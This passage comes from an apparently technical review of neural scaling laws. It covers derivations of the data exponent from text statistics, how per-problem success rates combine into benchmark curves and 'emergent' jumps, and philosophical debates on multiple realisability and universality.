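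The idea that the data determine the exponent predates all of these models. In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan treated a network as approximating a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface by dividing the surface into N patches and fitting a flat piece to each. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of that width, so the squared error shrinks as N^(−4/d) and the exponent is 4/d. An exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions. But text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious surface of this kind, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, so the explanation does not seem to apply.

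Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two quantities that describe the text itself. One is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For any two tokens μ and ν, we can compare how often ν appears exactly n places after μ with how often this would happen by chance:

C(n) = P(μ, with ν n places later) − P(μ) · P(ν)

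These differences form a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table's largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern, falls roughly as n^−β.

The other quantity is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy H_n is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach using only the last n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as n^−γ.

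The exponent follows in three steps:

1. Frequencies estimated from P tokens have a sampling error of about 1/√P. A correlation of strength n^−β is detectable only if it is larger than this.
2. A network trained on P tokens can therefore use context only up to a distance n*, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the network makes nearly full use of the context within that distance, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*. The loss above the limit then falls as (n*)^−γ, which gives

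L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and lower the loss above the limit by 35%.

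The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on increasingly large portions of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the theory's predictions, within their uncertainties, over most of the range. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths n have the same shape, even though a model's predictions from 5 tokens of context improve at a different rate from its predictions from 50. Dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ brought the measured curves approximately onto a single curve.

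The formula has no free parameters, in that the researchers did not adjust β or γ to fit how loss falls with data. They got β by counting pairs of tokens. They estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, because long contexts are too varied to count. The prediction is therefore not entirely independent of neural networks. But several architectures gave similar values of γ, and so did a method that looks up matching strings instead of training a network, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

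The third step makes a more important assumption, that networks learn quickly from context within reach, so that the limited reach accounts for most of the remaining loss. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the loss approached its limit faster than the overall exponent of 0.185 implies. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks. On some artificial data, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learn faster than the formula allows. The text therefore determines the exponent only within some class of architectures.

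The tests also covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and correlations may decay differently over such distances. In WikiText, the decay rate already changes at around 32 tokens.

### Random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires any power law in the data. They built a network of about 8,000 points and 53,000 random links, so a typical point has 13 neighbours. At each step, a walker moves to a neighbour chosen at random with equal probability, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict the next point. The walk visits all points roughly equally often, and correlations along it fade exponentially.

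The loss above a floor still fell roughly as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted these curves much better than exponentials, although other smooth functions might also have fitted well.

Sampling error alone gives a power law in data with an exponent of 1, which makes the power law here less surprising. Someone who only counted how often the walker went from each point to each neighbour would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D after D steps, because the squared error of an estimated frequency is inversely proportional to the number of observations.

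The result is consistent with the theory of text from Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, only the current point helps to predict the next one, so the transformer can improve only by using that point better, not by using a longer context. In their theory, this kind of improvement happens quickly, and the slower gains from longer contexts dominate once there is enough data. The random walks prove that a power law in the loss need not come from a power law in the data, but they don't prove that the power law in the loss for text arises in the same way.

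Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text matched real web text only in how often one token follows another. Small transformers trained on web text generated the more realistic text.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
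| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data affect the exponents. The parameter exponent drops most sharply between token-pair text and text from a one-layer transformer, where the next token begins to depend on tokens before the current one.

For real text, the data exponent of 0.41 is more than twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predict for TinyStories or WikiText. Part of the gap may come from how the two groups treat the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate it from the curve, while Cagnetta and colleagues use the full loss in their rescaled curves, as if the floor were negligible over the range they tested. Michaud and colleagues, for example, fitted their Pythia exponent of 0.083 without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including one nearly doubles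 the exponent.

The same kind of text can also fit or contradict Sous and Winer's model depending on how researchers train the network. The web-text figures in the table come from models trained with a special rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width. With a more standard rule, longer contexts and larger batches, the data exponent became the larger of the two, at 0.51 compared with 0.35 for the parameter exponent.

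### Fixed exponents, variable coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models all share the same exponents, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. Physicists call this kind of insensitivity to detail universality. The proposal extends the superposition theory, which both of them worked on, to training time and depth:

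L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, ℓ is the number of layers, and L_0 is the floor. The time exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink, and learning slows at a rate that Liu and Gore say hardly depends on the data. The width term comes from interference between features. The depth term is based on the assumption that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so doubling the number of layers halves this part of the loss.

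The number of parameters is roughly 12m²ℓ. If a developer chooses the best combination of width and depth for a given number of parameters, the formula implies a parameter exponent of 1/3. The data exponent is also 1/3 if the network sees each token once and training time grows in proportion to the data. Both published fits to Chinchilla's results are fairly close to these values. If the developer also divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the compute exponent should be 1/6, or about 0.167. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.16 from their own analysis of Chinchilla's data.

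The formula may also explain Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 finding that a network's shape hardly affects its loss. With the coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, loss is lowest when the network's width is about 64 times its number of layers, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds only a few per cent to the part of the loss above the floor. This is a success for a theory that starts from claims about how networks represent and process information.

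The evidence for the three exponents is uneven. Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. Their fits therefore show that the formula is compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would fit worse. For training time, they also let the exponent vary in four Pythia models and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. For width and depth, they estimated three constants from only six Pythia models, which is a weak test, although Chinchilla provides more data.

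Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer networks fit the proposal less well. Most of the networks' parameters are in the token vectors, so the parameter count grows only slightly faster than the width. If the loss fell in inverse proportion to width, the parameter exponent should be around 0.8, but Barkeshli and colleagues measured 0.35 and 0.50 on web text. Liu and Gore's formula is meant for large, well-trained models, and two layers may be too few for it to apply.

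Their proposal predicts a data exponent of 1/3, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts 0.14 or 0.185. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, its predictions become confident and the exponent rises to 1/3.

This reconciliation is difficult because, when a loss is the sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates. If limited context makes part of the loss fall with an exponent of 0.185, that part should eventually outweigh any part that falls with an exponent of 1/3. For the exponent to rise, the statistics of text would have to be different at longer distances, or networks would have to use correlations that the theory treats as undetectable.

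### Does the derivation need circuits?

If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, researchers can predict the data exponent from two numbers that describe the text, without knowing which circuits the network uses. A trained network must still contain mechanisms, such as induction heads, that use the correlations in the text. But the exponent would be the same for any circuits that learned quickly enough.

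Such a derivation does not reduce the scaling law to mechanisms, because changing the assumed circuits would not change the forecast. It depends on mechanisms only through its assumption that networks learn quickly from context within reach. Interpretability could help explain why deep transformers satisfy this assumption and which other architectures would.

The exponent also leaves much of the loss curve unexplained. Two networks can have the same exponent while one has twice the excess loss of the other at every scale, because its coefficient is twice as large. With a data exponent of 1/3, halving the coefficient reduces excess loss as much as using eight times as much data. Liu and Gore therefore think researchers should now try to explain the coefficients, which vary with data, architecture and training method. Circuits might matter more for the coefficient than for the exponent, since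 a better mechanism could lower the whole curve without making it steeper. So far, nobody has derived a coefficient from circuits.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The most direct test is to train the same architecture on texts with different values of β and γ. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts a different data exponent for each text, while Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 1/3 for all of them, with different coefficients. Shuffling a text's sentences would be one way to produce such texts. It weakens long-distance correlations but leaves token frequencies unchanged, so a theory based only on token frequencies would predict no change in either the exponent or the coefficient.

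Researchers could also extend the TinyStories experiment to far more data of the same kind. The exponent should stay near 0.185 if text statistics determine it, at least until the usable context reaches the model's maximum. It should rise towards 1/3 if Liu and Gore are right. Hiding all tokens beyond a certain distance would show how far back a network uses its context, and whether that range grows as P^(1/(2β)).

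For width, the experiment with toy networks needs to be repeated in real transformers. Researchers would train models of several widths on the same text, with the same number of layers, and use weight decay or another method to vary how many features the models store. If interference determines the exponent, it should be near 1 in models with strong superposition and move away from 1 in models with little. If the exponent stays the same while the measured overlaps change, the superposition theory is wrong about what determines it.

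All these comparisons require researchers to estimate the floor the same way for every model. Leaving out the floor changed the Pythia exponent by nearly a factor of two, which is about as large as the 1.8-fold difference between the rival predictions of 1/3 and 0.185.

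## How do results on single problems combine into benchmark curves?

Benchmarks are easier to break down into parts than the average loss over all text, because a researcher can measure how often a model solves each question and then calculate how the results combine. These calculations work well, but the combined curve can have a shape that no single question's curve has.

### Repeated attempts

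If attempts are independent, a model with a success rate of p on a problem fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially. Yet in 2024 Brown and colleagues found a much slower decline for whole benchmarks:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Once the model solves most problems, the left-hand side is close to the average failure rate, so average failure falls as a power law.

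Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both results can be true. In the simplest case, the success rates of the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over them gives

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k dp (from 0 to 1) = 1/(k + 1)

| Attempts | Failure on a problem with p = 0.5 | Failure on a problem with p = 0.01 | Average failure over all problems |
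|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | practically 0% | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The model soon solves the easy problems, and the hard ones then account for most of the average failure rate. After 99 attempts, 63% of the remaining failures come from the 1% of problems with success rates below 0.01. With more attempts, the model solves most of these too, and most of the remaining failures then come from even harder problems.

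The even spread is a special case. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that average failure falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law in average failure also implies this density. With b = 0.5, for example, the share of problems with a success rate below a small value x is proportional to √x, and making 100 times as many attempts reduces average failure only tenfold. If no problem had a success rate below 0.01, average failure would eventually fall exponentially. The exponent depends only on how many very hard problems there are, so it can't be used to infer anything about the rest of the benchmark.

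To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used results from Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The chance of failing every attempt at a problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts. This must happen if attempts are independent, so the distribution of success rates across problems is more informative. Near zero, it had the shape the explanation requires, although the highest success rate was often only 0.1 or 0.01. The exponents they calculated from the distributions closely matched those they fitted to the average curves. Both came from the same attempts, so the match confirms the explanation but is not a forecast of new results. On artificial data with a known exponent, estimating the exponent from the distribution gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

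They offer two conjectures about why success rates have this distribution: benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results that follow a power law. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent depends partly on the people who chose the problems. Similarly, in Hutter's memorising learner, the error on each item decays exponentially and the power law comes from the item frequencies.

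### Learning curves in psychology

Psychologists encountered the same effect long before language models. When people practise a task, the average time they need falls roughly as a power of the number of trials. Averaging can produce this "power law of practice" even if no individual follows it, though for decades many psychologists treated it as a fact about how individuals learn. Suppose each person's excess time (the time above their eventual best) falls exponentially, as e^(−rt) after t trials, and people differ in their learning rate r. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average excess time is 1/(t + 1), the same curve as for evenly spread success rates.

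In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort re-examined data from individual learners and found that exponential curves fitted the data better than power laws did. Averaging had biased the comparison towards the power law. A theory of a mental process that produces power-law learning would then be explaining something that doesn't happen in any individual learner. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake by looking inside a model for the mechanism behind a benchmark's power law.

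### How scoring creates sudden jumps

Averaging can make sudden changes look smooth, as it may for polygenic tokens, but scoring can make smooth changes look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q^10. In the table, the loss per token roughly halves from each row to the next, as it would at regular intervals along a scaling law.

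| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about one answer right. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the two weakest models lacked the ability and that it appeared suddenly in the third, although the loss fell steadily from each model to the next.

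This calculation was central to a dispute that began in 2022, when researchers reported "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear in larger ones at sizes nobody had predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the choice of score. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

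Their second piece of evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had labelled emergent occurred under just two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

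The argument explains arithmetic scores well, though it assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. It doesn't show that every jump comes from the way answers are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at many points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Performance began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain value, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps remain under smoother scores, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the 2023 paper's formula for detecting jumps, because four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%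 would fall below the threshold despite the leap at the end.

Jumps can also appear in measures without right or wrong answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary statistics, and interpreted them as a real reorganisation of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a supposed jump survives changes to the scoring method, the prompt and the subset of questions, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. Circuit research could help with the last check, because a circuit that forms at the same point as the jump would be evidence that scoring did not create it.

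### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A smooth score is not necessarily easy to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how multiple-choice accuracy depends on a model's probabilities. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and calculated the score for each question in stages:

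1. Take the log of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write.
2. Turn this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options' probabilities add up to 1.
4. Count the answer as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

For each question, they then measured how strongly the result of each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The second stage doesn't change the ranking of the models, so it left the rank correlations unchanged. After the third, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth lowered the correlations further. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore them.

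The third stage makes accuracy harder to forecast because it depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right option.

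To forecast accuracy, a researcher needs to know which wrong options are close in probability to the right answer on each question. An average over many questions doesn't provide this. If a wrong option's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on one question and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 on another, the average stays the same, but the first change may turn a right answer into a wrong one while the second has no effect.

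*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling training loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no trend. The details of the test also affected the result. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer options. This is consistent with wrong options affecting the trend, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

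*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results when developers fix the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The logarithm of benchmark accuracy then follows a simple power law in training compute, so developers can predict accuracy without first predicting the loss. The two findings are compatible if accuracy is predictable within a uniform family of models but not across different training data and test formats.

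### Learning the format before the knowledge

In reply to the mirage argument, Michaud, who developed the quantization model, has said that a model may learn the format of the answers before the knowledge they require. On a question with options A to D, a model that has learned only to answer with one of these letters gives each a probability of about 25%. If it previously gave the right letter a probability of 1%, its loss on the question falls from 4.6 to 1.4 without any new knowledge of the subject. A later, sudden gain in knowledge could lower the loss only by the remaining 1.4. A continuous score can therefore improve long before the model gains the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure, and can make that ability seem to appear more gradually than it did.

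The multiple-choice study fits this account, because the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rose as compute increased. The experiments in which Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B also fit, because the models that stayed near zero on MMLU had not learned the required format. The 0.5B models split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data. With the same mixture, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format in all 80 runs.

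### Two groups of models behind one average

Averaging over training runs can hide as much variation as averaging over questions. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used sentences where the two rules give different answers, so a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that always follows the other scores 0%.

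With three layers, most models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been 70%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that each apply the rules inconsistently, or from two groups that have each learned a different rule perfectly. An interpretability researcher who examined one six-layer model might find a circuit for either rule, but neither circuit alone would explain the average.

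Their addition experiment shows how a jump can arise from gradual change. As the networks grew, the share of models that could add numbers longer than any in training rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value at a certain size, and a single training run usually scores close to the most common value. There was also a real threshold, since no model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the width varied instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold.

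For each addition problem, Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token of the answer. The models still fell into two groups on this continuous measure, so the groups were not an artefact of exact-match scoring. On MMLU, the models formed groups in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The training losses of the 80 retrained models, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. A scaling law for training loss can therefore be reliable even when the result on a particular skill depends on the random seed.

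### Forecasting from easier versions of a benchmark

If small models score zero, their scores contain no trend to extrapolate. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models help. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third combines the model's logits with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score near zero without it. They fit one formula to all the results:

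accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are fitted constants, including F, the minimum accuracy. Giving a model more help has much the same effect as making it larger, so results from small models with help indicate how large models would perform without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

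The third method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

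This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities develop gradually, at levels too low for the ordinary score to detect. But the formula doesn't describe a mechanism. It would give the same forecast whether models need less help because they reason better, know more facts or follow partial solutions better.

### From item difficulty to circuits

Researchers can calculate the whole curve for repeated attempts from the model's success rate on each problem. This derives an aggregate from facts about individual cases more completely than any effort so far to calculate a language model's error rate from its components. Physicists have to assume independence for gases, but here the attempts are independent because the software samples each one afresh. However, researchers find the success rates by running the model rather than by analysing its circuits, and two models with entirely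 different circuits would have the same curve if their success rates on each problem were the same.

A mechanistic account of difficulty would predict a model's success rate on a problem from the model's internals and the problem's features. It could, for example, distinguish problems that the model solves very rarely from those it can never solve. If a model fails a problem a thousand times, its success rate could be zero, or it could be one in 100,000. This matters for forecasts because if 1% of the problems are impossible for the model, its average failure rate cannot fall below 1%, however many attempts it makes.

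It might also explain the exponent. Suppose solving a problem takes several steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A problem with m steps then has a success rate of 0.5^m. Suppose also that there are 70% as many problems with four steps as with three, 70% as many with five as with four, and so on. Doubling the number of attempts lets the model solve problems that are one step longer, which leaves about 70% of the previous failures. The average failure rate therefore falls roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent of 0.51.

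In this invented example, the benchmark determines how common long problems are, and the model's mechanisms determine how reliable each step is. If a better mechanism raised step reliability from 50% to 70%, the exponent would rise from 0.51 to 1. To make such a forecast for a real model, researchers would have to identify the steps, calculate each step's reliability from the circuits that perform it, and check whether errors in different steps are independent.

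## Does it matter which mechanism produces a behaviour?

Two language models with entirely different circuits can have the same curve of success over repeated attempts. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that the laws of a higher-level science are autonomous, because lower-level details make no difference to them. If this is true of scaling laws and benchmark curves, circuits may be the wrong place to look for an explanation.

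A law can be called autonomous because people can state and use it without knowing the details, or because nobody could derive it from the details, even with complete knowledge of them. The gas law is autonomous only in the first sense, since people used it long before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules.

### Pegs, beads and cheques

Multiple realisability means that different mechanisms can produce the same higher-level behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, philosophers first used it to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. If a silicon creature could feel pain, pain can't be the same thing as a particular pattern of activity in neurons.

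Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a square an inch on each side and a circle an inch across. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the sizes and shapes explain this. He thought a description of every atom in the peg would be at best a "terrible" explanation, because a peg with different atoms and the same dimensions would behave the same way.

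Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, breaks this argument into three premises:

1. Higher-level sciences give good explanations that use multiply realisable properties.
2. If a property is multiply realisable, a lower-level science can't explain what that property explains, or can explain it only feebly.
3. If higher-level sciences explain things that lower-level sciences can't, reductionism is false.

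Sober rejects the second premise. An explanation can contain more than someone wants to know and still be an explanation. The colour of the peg, by contrast, explains nothing, because it has no effect on whether the peg fits. If different cigarettes cause cancer through different ingredients, chemists who identify those ingredients still help to explain why smokers get cancer.

Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) applies multiple realisability to laws. His example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives good money out of circulation. On the strict view of reduction that he attacks, reducing this law to physics requires a bridge law that describes every monetary exchange in physical terms. But people pay with shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques, so the physical description would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thinks that such a list does not pick out a natural kind, a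 class that a science can have laws about. A statement linking monetary exchange to the list would therefore not be a law, and the reduction would fail.

Fodor accepts, however, that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and that physicists could explain case by case how each kind of exchange comes to follow Gresham's law. He regards such explanations as the real purpose of reduction. He also expects lower-level sciences to explain the exceptions to higher-level laws, since one of the physical forms that a higher-level kind can take may lack the usual physical connection to the outcome. His argument therefore rules out a neat match between the vocabularies of two sciences, but not a derivation that treats each mechanism separately.

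Sober writes out such a derivation. If P and Q are the higher-level properties, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the mechanisms that can produce P, it runs:

- Each A_i leads to a corresponding B_i.
- A system has P exactly when it has one of the A_i.
- A system has Q exactly when it has one of the B_i.
- Therefore, a system with P will have Q.

Transformers can implement copying in more than one way. Ordinary models need two layers to do this, while smeared-key models need only one. A researcher can show that each design raises the logit of the repeated token, and conclude that a network with either design will predict repeated text better. This explains the improvement even if the researcher doesn't know which design the network has.

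Fodor would reply that a statement with "or" in it is not a law. Sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and friction produces heat, but there is no further law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Sober answers that it is hard to say which statements this rules out. The law that water boils above 100°C could be rewritten to say that it boils at 101°C or 102°C and so on, and nobody objects to that law.

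Sober has the stronger argument, but he is defending what is possible in principle. His derivation is useful only if the list of mechanisms is short. Each MMLU question has a different query circuit, so a derivation from these circuits would be no shorter than running the model. How much of a problem multiple realisability is therefore depends on how many mechanisms there are and how well they group together, which is an empirical question.

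### When the mixture changes

Sober's treatment of probabilities is more directly relevant to benchmark scores. Suppose a property P has two possible mechanisms, A₁ and A₂, which lead to Q with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of systems that use each mechanism, then

probability of Q given P = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂

The higher-level probability is a weighted average, so it stays the same only while the mixture of mechanisms does. Sober therefore doubts that it would count as a law if laws have to hold at all times.

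Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to turn statements into questions. Most learned the correct rule, but some learned a wrong one. If a different set of training examples changed those proportions, the average score would change too, and someone who knew only the first average could not predict the second.

Jaegwon Kim, one of the main critics of the argument from multiple realisability, used a similar point against it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* cites him for the objections that the different mechanisms may have something in common after all, and that a property with many mechanisms may be unusable in causal explanations. Kim's example for the second objection is jade, a name for two different minerals. Tests on a thousand pieces of one mineral are not evidence about the other, so they would not support a law about all jade. Similarly,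 if two families of models reach the same score by different mechanisms, experiments on one family don't justify predictions about the other.

Philosophers who share Kim's doubts often settle for local reductions, which explain human pain, for example, but not pain in general. Sober objects that this does not reduce explanations that refer to pain in general. According to *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Fodor still thought in 1997 that multiple realisability refutes the reduction of psychology to physics.

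Even local reductions would be valuable for language models. An account of benchmark accuracy would still be a derivation if it held only for Pythia. A scaling law that covers several architectures needs more than a local reduction.

### Do different networks find the same circuits?

These arguments all assume that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Whether this is true of language models depends on how finely one describes the mechanisms.

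Separately trained models most often learn the same mechanism when the task is simple. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to find the largest of four numbers, and all of them did it in the same way.

Induction heads are the best evidence of agreement across sizes. They form in nearly all ordinary transformers with more than one layer, and Aoyama and colleagues found that model size doesn't significantly affect when they form. Kim's first objection fits this case well. The smeared-key models lack the usual two-layer circuit, so their mechanism is different at the level of heads and layers, but they use the same algorithm of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

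Circuits match less closely across models on the Mary and John task, where those in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M differ at least partly. The mechanism can also change within a single model during training, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

Different seeds can also produce different solutions, as in the six-layer models that learned opposite rules for forming questions. The training data favoured neither rule, so the random starting weights or the order of the examples must have determined which one each model learned. Such differences do not always affect the training loss, as with Zhao and colleagues' retrained Qwen models.

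The clearest case of two mechanisms producing nearly the same score comes from Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, who trained a pair of billion-parameter models, one with an incentive to copy and one without. The models' average few-shot scores were about equal on ordinary prompts, but the model trained without the incentive scored clearly higher on average when the right answer was missing from the examples.

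The best evidence on overall loss comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who compared networks of different shapes and found that one with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. Any computation that takes ten successive layers in the deeper network can't exist in the same form in the shallower one, so at least some of their circuits must differ. This supports the premise that different mechanisms can give nearly the same loss. It doesn't show that every mechanism would, because training selected both networks for low loss.

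### Why details can wash out

When many different systems obey the same law, the agreement needs explaining. For example, as a liquid and its vapour approach a certain temperature and pressure, called the critical point, the difference between their densities shrinks to zero. Close to this point, the difference is proportional to how far the temperature is from its critical value, raised to a power of about one third. The power is the same for chemically unrelated fluids, and it also describes how some magnets lose their magnetism. This is called universality, and *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave alike despite differences in their physical features.

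Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, base an account of explanation on cases of this kind. A minimal model is a very simplified one that reproduces the large-scale behaviour of real systems. They argue, roughly, that very different systems show the same pattern, and that one can demonstrate that the details distinguishing these systems are irrelevant to it. On their account, a minimal model in the same class explains the pattern because of this demonstration, not because it shares certain features with the real systems.

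Averaging random numbers shows how such a demonstration works. The procedure starts with many independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution, which has a mean of zero. Each round adds the numbers in pairs and divides each sum by √2, and the next round does the same to the results. Each round multiplies the cumulant of order k by 2^(1 − k/2). Cumulants are the statistics that ARC's algorithms track through a network.

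| Cumulant | Factor per round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Second (variance) | 1 | Unchanged |
| Third (skewness) | 0.71 | 1/32 of its original value |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1/1,024 of its original value |

After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 of the original quantities, and the variance is almost all that remains of the original distribution. Dice, coin tosses and measurement errors all end up close to a bell curve. Physicists use a more elaborate version of this procedure, called renormalisation, to find which details of a fluid still matter at large scales.

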